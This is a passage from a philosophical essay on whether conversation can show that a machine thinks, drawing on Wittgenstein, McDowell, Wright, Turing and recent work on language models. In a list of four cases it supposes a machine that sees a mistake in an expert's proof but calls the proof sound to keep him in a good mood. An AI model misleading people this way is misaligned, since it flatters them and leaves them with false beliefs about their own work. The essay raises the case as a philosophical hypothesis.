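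The other response to the sceptic is to reject the question. If the meaning of a statement is fixed by when people may assert it and when they must withdraw it, there is no further fact for knowledge to consist in. Wright answers that the sceptic does not need such a fact, because he can argue from the nature of assertion. A chess player can be right to advance a bishop even if he fully expects to retreat it three moves later. But someone who asserts something offers others information to act on, and he can't properly do that if he expects to withdraw it, or even if he thinks he can't tell whether he will.

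So if the experts announce that the machine thinks, they commit themselves to expecting that nothing will overturn the claim. They have followed the machine's conversation for months, so they have fairly good grounds for expecting that nothing it says will do so. But they know nothing about how it works, and so have much less to go on in predicting what its engineers will one day report. Wright points out that such an expectation is an inference from the present to the future, and that a convention about the word "pain", or "think", doesn't justify it. He also warns that claiming only a reasonable opinion, rather than knowledge, will not help, because both kinds of assertion carry the same expectations. For this reason he calls knowledge "something of a red herring" in discussions of scepticism.

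### Knowing on grounds that could mislead

Many philosophers would reject McDowell's argument at a much earlier step, because they think people can know things on grounds that do not exclude error. Suppose two travellers look up at station clocks that both show ten past three. One clock is working, and the other stopped yesterday. The traveller looking at the working clock surely knows the time, though he has done no more than the other, and a stopped clock would have looked the same to him. The difference is that his clock is working, and he doesn't need to have checked it.

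On this view, the step from "the ground is compatible with the claim being false" to "for all he knows, the claim is false" is a mistake. What is possible for all someone knows depends on everything he knows. If the traveller knows that it is ten past three, it is false that for all he knows it is some other time, even if the look of the clock is compatible with other times. McDowell can't use the step to show that the traveller doesn't know, since it assumes that he knows nothing beyond his ground. Still, the way people talk gives McDowell some support. Someone who says "I know she is in pain, but my grounds leave it open that she isn't" sounds as though he is taking back his claim to know.

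Tyler Burge has developed a view of this kind about perception. According to the summary in *Is knowledge like putting* (2011), a perceptual state can support a belief without guaranteeing its truth, even when the belief is true, and the perceiver need not be able to identify that support by reflection. McDowell replied in his book *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge*, agreeing that perception is a fallible capacity. But he thinks it a mistake to infer that what it gives us must always fall short of a guarantee. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his claim that when all goes well the warrant "is indefeasible; it cannot be undermined".

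A basketball player who makes nine free throws in ten has a fallible ability, but when she succeeds, the ball goes all the way through the hoop. Similarly, our ability to recognise thought might sometimes fail and still, when it succeeds, make us aware of the thought itself.

But everyone can see whether the ball went in, and we credit the player with an ability because we have counted her successes. Beran's objection to the Turing test applies here too, since nobody has a separate way to check a verdict that a machine thinks. The travellers' clock raises the same difficulty. The traveller knows the time because station clocks mostly work. For the panel in Leeds to know in the same way that a machine thinks, conversation must be as reliable a guide to thought in machines as station clocks are to the time, and the months of questioning have not shown that it is.

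### Telling the good case from the bad

McDowell admits that we can be wrong about which kind of case we are in. Conant (2025), in *Resolute Disjunctivism*, quotes his remark that infallible knowledge of how things seem "falls short of infallible knowledge as to which disjunct is in question". McDowell's critics think he has not seen how much this admission weakens his position.

Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, allows that McDowell may be right about experience but argues that the sceptic can still press the argument. As long as good and deceptive cases can be indistinguishable, a cautious observer can always make the weaker claim that he is either perceiving something or being deceived. In ordinary life, people go straight from this to the claim that they are perceiving it. They are entitled to do so only if they are entitled to discount deception, and the perception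 cannot give them that entitlement because they need it before they may treat the experience as a perception.

He gives the example of someone who watches a footballer kick the ball between the posts while his team-mates celebrate and the referee reacts. Normally this is an excellent reason to believe that the footballer has scored. But if the watcher knows that there is a film studio nearby, and that what he saw is as likely to be a staged scene as part of a real match, it gives him no reason to believe this. He first has to find out, perhaps by asking a bystander, whether the game is genuine. Once he learns that it is, he may believe that there was a goal, but it would be absurd for him to treat the goal as additional evidence that the game is genuine.

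Wright applies the same pattern to other minds. A footballer lies screaming with a shattered shin. The sceptic says that this supports the claim that he is in pain only for someone who already has reason to believe that there are other minds. Few people will worry about this in the footballer's case. The worry is much less far-fetched when the experts conclude from a particular reply that the machine has noticed a gap in a proof, because they may be assuming that it is the kind of thing that notices gaps.

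They could answer that a long, varied conversation supports both claims together. Wright allows that where scenes like the one on the pitch seldom occur except in real matches, seeing one is evidence both that there is a match and that there has been a goal. The answer therefore depends on whether conversations like these seldom occur without thought. If conversation is a criterion of thought, the experts may be entitled to assume this unless something counts against it. But being entitled to assume something is less than having a reason to believe it, and the sceptic cares about this difference.

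Dennis (2014), in *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, raises a related objection to Pritchard's version of McDowell's view. On that view, someone who sees that something is so has a reason that guarantees its truth, and can tell by reflection that he has it. Pritchard recognises that this seems to conflict with the belief that illusions can be indistinguishable from genuine perceptions. He tries to resolve the conflict by distinguishing evidence that favours one possibility over another from the ability to tell them apart. A visitor to the zoo couldn't tell a zebra from a skilfully painted mule, but he has good reason to think that zoos don't paint their mules. Dennis argues that this solution is incompatible with the conclusion McDowell needs, and that McDowell's own solution relies on a mistaken conception of fallibility. He thinks McDowell must either deny that illusions can be indistinguishable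 from genuine perceptions or give up the claim that perception can give a warrant that nothing could defeat.

McDowell's defenders could try to weaken this dilemma by pointing out that indistinguishability can hold in only one direction. A very drunk man may be unable to tell that he is unfit to drive, although a sober man can tell that he is fit. Similarly, perhaps the panel in Leeds can tell that its machine is thinking, even though the panel in Lyon can't tell that its own machine isn't. But drink has impaired the drunk man's judgement, whereas the members of the Lyon panel are as clever and careful as their colleagues, and the only thing wrong with their situation is the machine. This makes them more like the visitor looking at a painted mule, and it is much harder to believe that a visitor looking at a zebra can tell by looking that it isn't a painted mule.

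Champagne instead criticises McDowell's claim that thinkers have a standing obligation to reflect on the credentials of their beliefs. He argues that anyone with this obligation can never simply trust an experience. He mentions a colleague who checks four times that she has unplugged the coffee-maker, and wonders why she stops at four. His remedy, taken from C. S. Peirce, is to let doubt begin only when something we did not seek out disrupts a habit. This is sensible advice about everyday matters like the coffee-maker, and about other people, but it gives less guidance about the first machine of its kind, because nobody has yet formed a settled habit of treating such machines as thinkers or as non-thinkers.

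### Two demands on a test

We can see what this dispute means for a test of machine thought by comparing it with a test that works perfectly. A whole number is divisible by three if its digits add up to a multiple of three. The digits of 7,413 add up to 15, so it is divisible by three. This test meets two demands. We can tell that a number passes without already knowing whether it is divisible by three, and passing rules out the possibility that it isn't. In a later paper, Wright distinguishes defeasible evidence from fallible evidence, which may turn out to be faulty. The digit test is fallible because we can add badly, but if the sum is right, nothing we learn later about the number could defeat the result.

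Tests for genuine banknotes usually meet only one of these demands. A shop assistant can see that a note glows correctly under an ultraviolet lamp without knowing whether it is genuine, but a good enough forgery would glow too. No forgery could pass the test of having been issued by the central bank, but nobody could tell that a note had passed it without finding out that the note was genuine.

On the defeasible reading, conversation resembles the lamp. The panels in Leeds and Lyon can both establish that their machines have followed the plot of a story or corrected a faulty proof, at least if these achievements are described without assuming that the machines think. But a machine that passes may still not think. If a speaker's history helps to make a remark a criterion, even the first demand is only partly met, because a transcript doesn't record that history. A defender of the reading could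 come closer to meeting the second demand by adding conditions, such as that nobody is typing the replies, but judges can't check these by conversation. The closer such a test came to ruling out a wrong answer, the harder it would be to tell whether a machine had passed.

On McDowell's account, passing is like having been issued by the bank, in that a machine that really meets the criterion thinks. It is less obvious that his account fails the first demand, because he need not say that the experts in Leeds knew the answer before they began. He can say that they learnt it by talking to the machine, much as people learn what their friends think by talking to them. But on this account, a judge who is undecided about whether the machine thinks is also undecided about whether it has passed. Suppose a sceptical colleague reads the transcript and says that the machine only seems to be following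 the argument. The panel can't reply that the machine has passed, since that is what he disputes. The panel can show him the transcript again, but the panel in Lyon could do the same.

To meet both demands, a test of thought would need a behaviour that judges could identify without deciding whether the machine thinks, and that no machine without thought could produce. Passing would then be logically sufficient for thinking, so anyone convinced by the Blockhead argument will expect any behavioural test to fail at least one of the demands.

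If people can know things on grounds that could mislead them, whether behaviour is a criterion or a symptom of thought matters less to the panels than to philosophers. Either way, the experts in Leeds may know that their machine thinks, while those in Lyon are only entitled to say that theirs does. McDowell would explain this by saying that the Leeds panel had a better ground. A defender of defeasible criteria would say that both panels had the same ground, and that it was not misleading in Leeds. Neither explanation gives a panel a way to find out whether it knows that its machine thinks or is only entitled to say so.

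## Whether the word "think" reaches machines at all

The experts in Leeds and Lyon disagree with their critics about what a conversation can show, but both sides assume that a machine is the kind of thing that could think. Some readers of Wittgenstein reject this assumption. A thermometer can't be a good or bad guide to the temperature of a number, because numbers don't have temperatures. Similarly, if it makes no sense to say that a machine thinks, its conversation can't be a criterion or a symptom of thinking, so the two sides would need to settle whether it makes sense before they could have their dispute.

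### Toothache and the number three

Wittgenstein raises the question twice in the Blue Book. The first time, he is discussing people who refuse to call thinking an activity of the hand because it seems to be an event in private consciousness. They express this objection by asking whether a machine could think. Wittgenstein puts off answering and asks whether a machine can have toothache. Most people will want to say that it can't, and he asks whether they mean that no machine has had toothache in all our past experience. They obviously don't, since nobody has checked, so he says that the impossibility they have in mind is a logical one.

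When Wittgenstein returns to the subject, he contrasts thinking with liquefying a gas. Someone who asked a hundred years earlier whether a machine could liquefy a gas knew what the machine would have to do, but not whether anyone could build it. He says the trouble with a thinking machine is that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. The trouble is not that we don't yet know of a machine that could do the job.

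Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, distinguish two readings of Wittgenstein on whether a machine can think. On the simpler reading, he holds that concepts alone settle the question. On the other, he wants to know why talk of a thinking machine sounds absurd when talk of a machine producing the outward signs of thinking does not, and he suspects that we are misled by picturing thought as located in the head or in private consciousness. A notebook entry of February 1931, quoted in Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, supports the second reading. In it Wittgenstein writes that he can clearly imagine a machine that behaves in every detail like a human being in pain, and that he could also call another person's body, or his own, a machine that has pains. He would hardly have written this if he thought that "a machine has pains" was nonsense of the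 same kind as "3 is green".

The comparison with the number 3 is also weaker than it looks. Nothing could tempt us to call a number green, but people who talk to a machine for long enough are often tempted to say that it has understood them, and can point to the replies that tempt them. Toothache suits Wittgenstein's purpose better, because a machine has no teeth, but thinking has no organ that we can see a machine lacks.

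### What is like a human being

In remark 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. In remark 359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain. He responds by asking whether we should call the human body such a machine, and adds that it surely comes as close as possible to being one. In remark 360 someone protests that a machine surely can't think. Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. We say only of a human being and what is like one that it thinks, though we also say it of dolls "and no doubt of spirits too". He advises us to look at the word "think" as a tool.

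These remarks don't exclude machines. They make the ascription of thought depend on a likeness to human beings, but leave open what that likeness must be. A doll has a face and hands but does nothing. A spirit in a story may have no solid body, but it answers questions and holds grudges. A machine that only converses is more like a spirit than a doll.

The doll is a weak precedent because, as Nyiri points out, we ascribe thoughts to dolls when we pretend they are alive. A girl who says her doll is thinking about supper can't be mistaken, and nobody would question a machine for months to find out whether it thinks in that sense. But people who believed in ghosts meant what they said about them and understood one another. If it makes sense to say that a ghost thinks, even though there may be no ghosts, then lacking a living human body isn't enough to make "it thinks" nonsense.

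In *Knowledge of Other Minds* (1958), Malcolm argued that things without the human form, or anything like it, not only do not but cannot satisfy the criteria for thinking. He was responding to the philosopher H. H. Price, who had suggested that if the rustling leaves of an oak formed intelligible words and told him something new, he would have evidence that the oak had a mind like his own. Malcolm replied that people show they understand words by what they do as well as by what they say, and an oak can't look at things, point to them or fetch them.

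Malcolm's argument is persuasive about some remarks. If an oak announced that a bus was coming, it would be hard to say what its noticing the bus could consist of. The argument is less persuasive about a proof, since a mathematician shows that he has followed one mainly by what he says and writes. It also counts more against machines that only converse, which Daniel Dennett has called "bedridden", than against machines in general. Turing suggested in his 1948 report that the sure way to produce a thinking machine would be to give it cameras, microphones and wheels and let it "roam the countryside". Such a machine could look, point and fetch. Malcolm could ask whether it was enough like a human being, but his argument doesn't settle how much likeness we require.

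### An attitude towards a soul

Another argument doesn't depend on the human form. In section iv of part II of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers someone who says he believes another man is not an automaton. Wittgenstein thinks this doesn't yet make sense when said just like that. He writes, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul", and adds that he is not of the opinion that the man has a soul.

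Beran takes up an interpretation of this passage by the philosopher Peter Winch. According to Winch, we are "set up" from the beginning to respond to other people as beings with souls. When we reason about them, we take it for granted that they think, rather than inferring it from their speech. Beran infers that criteria have a more limited use than Turing's followers suppose. When we are looking for something or are in doubt, we use them to find out about particular moods, ideas and dispositions, such as whether a colleague is annoyed or has had second thoughts, but not to find out whether she is a thinking being. Beran suggests that, if anything, we hear the sounds people make as meaningful speech only because we already treat them as thinkers.

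He supports this by observing that nobody regards an eloquent intellectual as more of a thinking being than a taciturn peasant, even if they are tempted to say that the intellectual thinks better. If we concluded from people's performance that they were thinking beings, we might expect to find some who were only partly thinking beings.

If Beran is right, the experts who say their machine has noticed a gap in a proof are like the man who believes he has seen a goal without knowing whether the match is real. They may be using the right criterion for noticing a gap, but they have assumed that the machine can notice anything at all.

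Small children fit this account well. A baby would fail any test of conversation, yet its parents talk to it, comfort it and wonder what it wants, without having concluded from its behaviour that it thinks. Beran says that we prefer to describe small children as not yet having developed thinking rather than as lacking it. He compares them with a series of increasingly accomplished chatbots, and notes that "for some reasons" we don't describe machines the same way. One possible reason is that babies are the children of people who talk, and nearly all of them learn to talk. If this is why we treat them as we do, our attitude depends on facts about them, even though we never infer it from those facts.

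Parrots fit it less well. A parrot can learn to say whole sentences, sometimes on suitable occasions, but we still don't say that it thinks in the human sense. Beran takes this to show that speech is not what makes us treat something as a thinker. But it may only show that parrots speak badly. If a parrot listened to a story, summarised the plot, complained about the ending and the next morning raised a point it had forgotten to make, its owners would probably soon be arguing with it. What it said would have changed their attitude to it, perhaps without their inferring anything.

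People can take the attitude towards an unknown voice on the telephone without seeing a human body. A woman takes a call from a delivery driver who can't find her house. She gives him directions and apologises for the missing number on the gate. She can't see him and hasn't inferred that he thinks. She takes it for granted that there is a person on the line, which is no longer always safe to assume. If the replies come too promptly, she may suspect a machine. She then wants to know whether the caller is a human being, and symptoms such as the sound of breathing are enough for that. If she learns that it was a machine, she will probably feel silly for having apologised, but if the parcel arrives she may still say that the machine understood her directions. Beran would have to say that she now means this figuratively, though she may not be aware of any change in what she means.

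The argument from attitudes has a more general weakness, which is that we can be wrong about things we haven't inferred. A man who backs into a shop dummy and says "Sorry" hasn't inferred that it is a person, but he has made a mistake, and he realises it as soon as he notices that the dummy doesn't move.

People can also fail to take this attitude when they should. Nyiri discusses remarks in which Wittgenstein says that people with severe learning disabilities, "mental defectives" in the language of his time, may strike us as talking more automatically than we do. Nyiri's explanation is social: others don't treat them as full members of the community. But they were thinking beings however others treated them, so being a thinking being can't consist in other people's taking a certain attitude. The others were wrong, and one way to correct them would have been to draw their attention to what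 these people said and did. So behaviour does bear on whether something is a thinking being, even if people rarely infer from behaviour that it is one.

### Turing's forecast

Turing agreed with Wittgenstein that talk of thinking machines sounded wrong to most people. But in the 1950 paper he predicted that by 2000 educated people would have changed their views and their use of words so much that someone could say a machine was thinking without anyone objecting.

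Turing also explained why it sounded wrong to say that machines think, and his explanation conflicts with the Blue Book. Wittgenstein expected us to deny that past experience is our reason for saying machines can't think. Turing suspected that experience was behind many such judgements, including claims that a machine could never be kind, learn from experience or do something really new. As Livengood and Sytsma report, he thought that people see thousands of machines in their lifetimes, all ugly and each useful for only one purpose, and conclude that machines must be like this. They are generalising from machines with very little storage.

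Turing seems to be right about some of the items on this list. Engineers now routinely build machines that learn from experience, in a fairly ordinary sense, and few people hear a contradiction in saying so. Wittgenstein has the stronger case on toothache, since more storage would not bring a machine any nearer to having it. Thinking could be like learning or like toothache. People's sense that "a machine thinks" is absurd doesn't show which, because a hasty generalisation that everyone shares can feel like a logical truth.

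Wittgenstein's remark that "think" is a tool also leaves room for change, since people can put tools to new uses. Nyiri connects it with a passage in *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein's last notes, where Wittgenstein allows that certain events could make it impossible to go on with an old language-game, his term for a way of using words within some activity. If computers came to do things that would require intelligence in people, and people's attitudes to them changed at the same time, Nyiri would expect some psychological words to change meaning. He cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle's observations of children growing up with computers in the early 1980s. The older children came to say that computers "think" but do not "feel".

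### Thinking as something observers respond to

Shlomo Danziger attributes to Turing something like the view that a machine thinks once society agrees to say so. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, objects that Turing thought it absurd to settle the question by a poll and often mocked public opinion about machines. In the 1952 broadcast he complained that whenever people see how a machine does something, they say that they "wouldn't call it thinking". Proudfoot argues that someone who expected that reaction would not have designed the imitation game to win society over. Turing did forecast that usage would shift, but predicting what people will say is different from making it the standard of truth.

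Her own reading starts from a section of the 1948 report called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing says there that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. Peter Millican and Bernardo Gonçalves have taken "emotional" to be a warning against prejudice. Proudfoot takes it to mean that how we respond to a thing is part of the concept of intelligence, much as some philosophers hold that to be red is, roughly, to look red to normal people in normal light. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. On her formulation, Turing's criterion comes to this:

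A computer thinks if an average interrogator finds that it appears intelligent when it plays an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world.

"Unrestricted" means the interrogator may raise almost any topic, and an average interrogator is not an expert on machines. The mention of the actual world excludes giant look-up tables that are merely logically possible. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

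Proudfoot replies to the charge that this makes thinking subjective by arguing that the design of the game removes the usual sources of bias. The machine is out of sight, so its looks don't count against it. Interrogators also know that one of the players is a machine. In the early Loebner Prize contests, annual competitions for conversational programs, they were so afraid of being fooled that they would rather mistake a human for a machine than the reverse. If an interrogator tends to see minds everywhere, this should help both players equally over enough trials.

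These are good reasons to prefer the game to casual conversation, but they don't show that the response it measures is the relevant one. Winch's attitude to a soul is a way of treating someone that runs through a whole life with other people, whereas an interrogator only decides which of two hidden players is human. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, average interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt more often than they chose real people. Turing did not say how long the game should last, as Proudfoot notes, so on a literal reading of the formula, five minutes may have been enough to show that GPT-4.5 thinks. One could require a longer game, but then we need a reason to think the later verdict is better, and it is hard to give one without saying what the interrogator is supposed to get right. Colour raises less difficulty because people who disagree about a red thing usually come to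 agree when they see it in daylight, but judges who disagree about a machine often still disagree after months.

### What ordinary speakers say

Livengood and Sytsma don't accept that a poll is absurd. They think that if the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" matter to the question, somebody has to find out what those meanings are, and that philosophers are not always the best judges. They asked visitors to a website one of three questions: "Could a machine think?", "Could a computer think?" or "Could a robot think?" Participants answered yes or no and explained their answers. On a second page, those asked about machines or computers said whether computers are machines, and the others said whether robots are. The researchers counted only native English speakers aged 16 or over who completed the survey and had not taken a survey on the site before.

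| Question | Answered yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could a machine think? | 17 of 65 | 26.2% |
| Could a computer think? | 27 of 75 | 36.0% |
| Could a robot think? | 27 of 56 | 48.2% |

Only the difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant. All 56 people in the robot group agreed that robots are machines, and 138 of the 140 people in the other two groups agreed that computers are machines. If robots are machines, any robot that could think would be a machine that could think, so people should be at least as ready to say yes about machines as about robots, but they were much less ready. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the choice of noun seems to have influenced the answers more than it should have.

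Among those asked about machines, 15 of the 36 who took little or no part in organised religion said yes, compared with 2 of the other 29. Some participants said machines cannot think because they lack brains, while others said a computer could think because it has one. Older people were no more likely than younger ones to say no.

Turing's forecast had not come true for these participants, though the survey appears to be older than ChatGPT and the figures may have changed. The answers also don't look like responses to nonsense. It is hard to imagine a quarter of respondents saying yes if asked whether the number 3 could be green. But a small self-selected sample can't tell us much about English speakers in general, and a defender of the Blue Book could say that those who answered yes had a looser sense of "think" in mind. Livengood and Sytsma accept that one blunt question reveals little,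 since a person may use "machine" and "think" in a way that allows for thinking machines and still insist that there could be none. They recommend experiments that vary the cases people judge, to find out which features affect how people use the words.

In Sytsma's earlier work on pain, people were generally unwilling to ascribe pain to a simple robot with hard, metallic parts, but became mildly willing when its hands were soft and fleshy. They were generally willing to say that a simple robot could see. Flesh seems to matter for pain but hardly at all for seeing, which suggests that no single likeness to human beings decides whether all psychological words apply. Livengood and Sytsma don't report what matters for thinking.

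### Language models and the shared world

Writers who draw on Wittgenstein now have to say whether words like "think" apply to large language models, which converse far better than anything he imagined. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, takes remark 281 as his motto. His main subject is consciousness, but his method applies to other mental words. He holds that we learn whether to call a strange creature conscious by getting to know it through interaction in a shared world.

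Shanahan's example is the octopus. A report commissioned by the British government set out eight neurological and behavioural criteria for sentience and found with high confidence that octopuses meet seven. In 2022 Parliament recognised them as sentient in law. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith spent ten years following octopuses under water, and says this left him with no real doubt that they are conscious. Many people changed how they talk about octopuses and how they think we should treat them. Shanahan points out that they did so because of the animals' behaviour and nervous systems, which anyone can study, without having to enter the mind of an octopus.

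On this approach, a language model that only exchanges text is at a disadvantage, because we share so little of a world with it. Shanahan points out that if he says the thermostat thinks it is too cold, nobody expects to be able to discuss the weather with it, but if he says ChatGPT thinks a certain player is the Wimbledon champion, people do expect to be able to discuss tennis with it. He is still wary of taking such talk literally, because a simple conversational system can't check what it says against the world and correct itself. He prefers to say that it plays the part of someone with beliefs. He expects literal talk of belief to become more legitimate as designers give these systems ways to consult the world and act in it.

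On Shanahan's view, "believe" may come to apply to machines by degrees. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no improvement in the machines could make "understand" apply to them. Drawing on Wittgenstein and on Robert Brandom's account of language as a game of giving and asking for reasons, he holds that understanding is a status people confer on one another within a practice, not an internal property of a system. When a person talks to a language model, only the person judges whether the replies are correct, only people answer for the consequences, and a reply counts for something only if a person takes it up.

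Fenoglio calls his test for taking part in such a practice "not behavioral but positional". A participant must be open to challenge and sanction, and must bear the consequences of losing its entitlement to what it has said. He accepts that researchers have found some models able to report on their own internal states, though unreliably. He doesn't think this helps them meet the test, because "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position, but holds that a machine can't gain it on its own, however capable it becomes.

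This explains something that tests of conversation miss. When the experts' machine takes back a mistake, it loses no reputation or job, and nobody would think of suing it. But these facts probably concern some status other than understanding. A slave whose word had no standing in court might have understood a contract better than his owner. Fenoglio could reply that the slave still gave reasons to the people around him and asked for theirs, and that this informal standing is what matters. He would then have to explain why the machine gains no such standing from months of exchanging objections, answers and corrections with the experts, and it would be hard to do this without discussing what the machine did in those exchanges.

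### Discovery or decision

If Fenoglio is right, understanding is a status that some institution would have to grant a machine. Nobody could discover that a machine understands, just as an immigration officer could not discover that a foreigner is a citizen by talking to him. The question of whether a gas could be liquefied is at the other extreme, because everyone knew what would count as success and engineers only had to achieve it. Moor compares thinking to the hidden processes that a theory describes, which puts the question of whether machines think closer to the gas example.

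Turing and Wittgenstein argued about a similar choice in 1939, when Turing attended Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics. As Livengood and Sytsma recount, Wittgenstein wanted to call mathematical discoveries inventions. He discussed the first construction of a regular seventeen-sided polygon. Turing said the man who found it saw the analogy with constructing a pentagon. Wittgenstein thought the man had given "analogous" a new meaning, and Turing protested that "we all know what 'analogous' means". Wittgenstein replied that it was not *merely* a matter of giving a word a new meaning, since then they might as well make "analogous" mean "cushion". He said that in extending a word "one is responsible to certain things", and that people with a certain training must find the new use useful.

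Even for Wittgenstein, a decision to extend a word can be good or bad. Beran gives the example of flying. It was once absurd to speak of people flying, because only birds, angels and the like could fly, but it no longer is. No individual could have made this change by stipulation, and Beran thinks the same is true of "thinking machine". But people didn't extend the word "fly" arbitrarily either. Aeroplanes stay up, get to places and sometimes crash, which are among the things people want to know about when they ask whether something flies. Beran adds that flying is easier to demonstrate than thinking.

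The experts already have a reason to say that their machine thinks. To report what happened in a session, they need to say that it saw the point of an objection or changed its mind, and a list of the characters on the screen would leave out most of this. A reason against saying so is that the machine doesn't get tired of a problem or have to live with its decisions, and much of what people say about one another's thinking concerns such things. Speakers could apply to machines the part of the word's meaning that concerns following arguments and leave out the rest, as the children Turkle studied did with "think" and "feel". Nothing would force them to, so the change would be partly a decision. But only observation can show whether the machine does enough of the things that would make the new use worthwhile.

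If speakers began to apply "think" to machines because of how machines converse, people would learn and justify the new use partly by pointing to good conversation. Good conversation would then be a criterion of thought in machines, not a symptom. A sceptic could still ask whether "think" meant the same for machines as for people, since Wittgenstein warned in Zettel that a word's meaning can change with its criterion without people noticing.

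## Pretence, mimicry and the hidden author

People who talk to a machine and doubt that it thinks often say that it is only pretending. They mean to deny it a mind, but pretending, as we ordinarily understand it, requires one. Wittgenstein touches on this in the *Philosophical Investigations*. In remark 249 he asks whether we are perhaps over-hasty in assuming that an unweaned infant's smile is not a pretence, and on what experience we base the assumption. He adds that lying is a language-game that people have to learn like any other. In remark 250 he asks why a dog can't simulate pain, and whether it is too honest. Someone might teach a dog to howl on particular occasions as if it were in pain, he says, but the surroundings that would make this real simulation are missing.

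We rule out pretence in an infant's smile without investigating its sincerity, because an infant has no idea what other people take a smile to mean and so can't use one to mislead them. A dog isn't honest, since only someone who could lie can be honest, but Wittgenstein says it can't simulate pain because the surroundings needed for simulation are missing. He doesn't list these surroundings, but a boy who groans on the morning of a school test has them. The boy knows what his mother will conclude from the groans, wants her to conclude it, and will probably stop when she leaves the room.

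A smile can also be neither genuine nor pretended. Proudfoot (2013), in *Can a Robot Smile?*, discusses Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built to respond to people with changes of expression. When one man put his face very close to Kismet's, it drew back with a look of annoyance, and he rolled his chair away and apologised. Proudfoot separates a smile as an arrangement of features, which Kismet has, from a smile as a gesture with a meaning. On her reading of Wittgenstein, the gesture needs a varied play of expressions and a place in the rest of a life. She argues that Kismet's smile isn't friendly, kindly or malicious, because the robot does nothing else that goes with being any of these. By the same reasoning, its smile isn't insincere, whereas a salesman's can be because he also knows how to smile when he is pleased.

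Pretence also depends on genuine expression in another way. Zamuner's *Treating the Sceptic with Genuine Expression of Feeling* quotes a late remark of Wittgenstein's that there is an original, genuine expression of pain, which is therefore "not equally connected to the pain and to the pretence". The boy's groans can fool his mother only because people groan when they are really ill, and a community in which people had only ever pretended to be in pain would have nothing to copy.

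### Four cases

The machine that the experts have questioned for months might mislead them in several ways, and the word "pretending" fits only some of them.

- The machine pretends. It has noticed a mistake in an expert's proof, but it tells him that the proof is sound because it wants to keep him in a good mood.
- A person speaks through the machine. Someone in the next room types the replies, and the machine only displays them.
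- The machine mimics people, and nobody intends any deceit. Its replies resemble those of people who think because its makers copied them from such people, and the makers say so openly.
- The machine plays the imitation game. It has to pass for a human being because those are the rules.

If a person is typing the machine's replies, the thought behind them is the person's, just as the jokes a dummy tells are the ventriloquist's. The person may well be pretending to be a machine.

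Durt points out in *From Calculus to Language Game* that a machine pretending to be human in the imitation game would also need to make human mistakes, which don't come naturally to it. He concludes that the test shows whether a machine can simulate human thinking within certain limits, not whether it can think. This conclusion doesn't follow from the pretence, because the player has to hide that it is a machine, which is different from hiding that it doesn't think. A woman who disguised herself as a man to join the army wasn't also pretending to be brave. An interrogator who learns the truth has to give up the belief that he was talking to a human being, along with whatever the player told him about its childhood, but he can still believe that it understood his questions.

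The rules don't make the machine a pretender either. Footballers who practise free kicks sometimes line up plastic figures in place of defenders. The figures have a role in the exercise, but they aren't trying to stop the ball. Similarly, a machine can take the part of a player whose task is to mislead, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Whether it has that intention depends on the machine.

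### From pretending to thinking

If a machine really does pretend to think, there is a short argument that it thinks:

1. Whatever pretends acts with the intention of making others believe something false about itself.
2. Whatever acts with that intention thinks.
3. So whatever pretends to think does think.

The second premise seems safe, because intending to mislead people requires some idea of how things are, what they believe and what they will conclude from one's behaviour. So discovering that a machine has been pretending can't overturn the verdict that it thinks, and is the best possible support for it.

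By contrast, someone who pretends to be in pain must intend something but needn't be in pain, and usually isn't. Pretence threatens only the criteria for states that a pretender can do without. It threatens the criteria for sleep, which someone awake can feign, but not the criteria for wakefulness, since nobody can pretend to be awake while asleep. Pretence looks like an obvious threat to every criterion, perhaps because Wittgenstein's readers have mostly discussed it with pain in mind.

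The argument shows only that the pretender thinks something. A student who pretends to follow a proof is thinking, but he doesn't follow the proof. If the experts' machine noticed a mistake in a proof but told them the proof was sound, they were wrong about what it thought of the proof. In Avramides's terms, pretence is a good reason for thin doubt, which is about what someone is thinking, but no reason for thick doubt, which is about whether there is a mind there.

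The argument also doesn't apply to mimicry. A gopher snake shaking its tail in dry brush sounds like a rattlesnake, which misleads predators, but nobody supposes that the snake has considered what a predator will believe. If we call this pretending, the first premise is false, since the snake doesn't intend to mislead, and if we reserve the word for those who do, the snake isn't pretending. People who say a machine is "only pretending" to think probably have something like the snake in mind. The argument refutes them if they mean the word literally, but it doesn't answer the doubt they were trying to express.

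Shanahan's term "role play", which he uses for the way conversational systems talk as if they had beliefs, raises the same problem. A person playing a part knows that she isn't the character, so a system that played a part in this sense would think. Shanahan doesn't draw that conclusion, because there is always a particular person behind a human actor's part, whereas with these systems, he says, it is "role play all the way down". The systems don't keep to one character, since at each point many characters would be consistent with the conversation so far. If he is right, nobody behind the character has a view to conceal, and "pretends" is the wrong word. Where the part includes taking actions, he sees little difference between playing it and the real thing, since a real book arrives when a system playing a helpful assistant orders one.

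### The mimicry objection

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) give a careful account of why mimicry matters. They focus mainly on consciousness, but their analysis is general, and they also apply it to knowledge.

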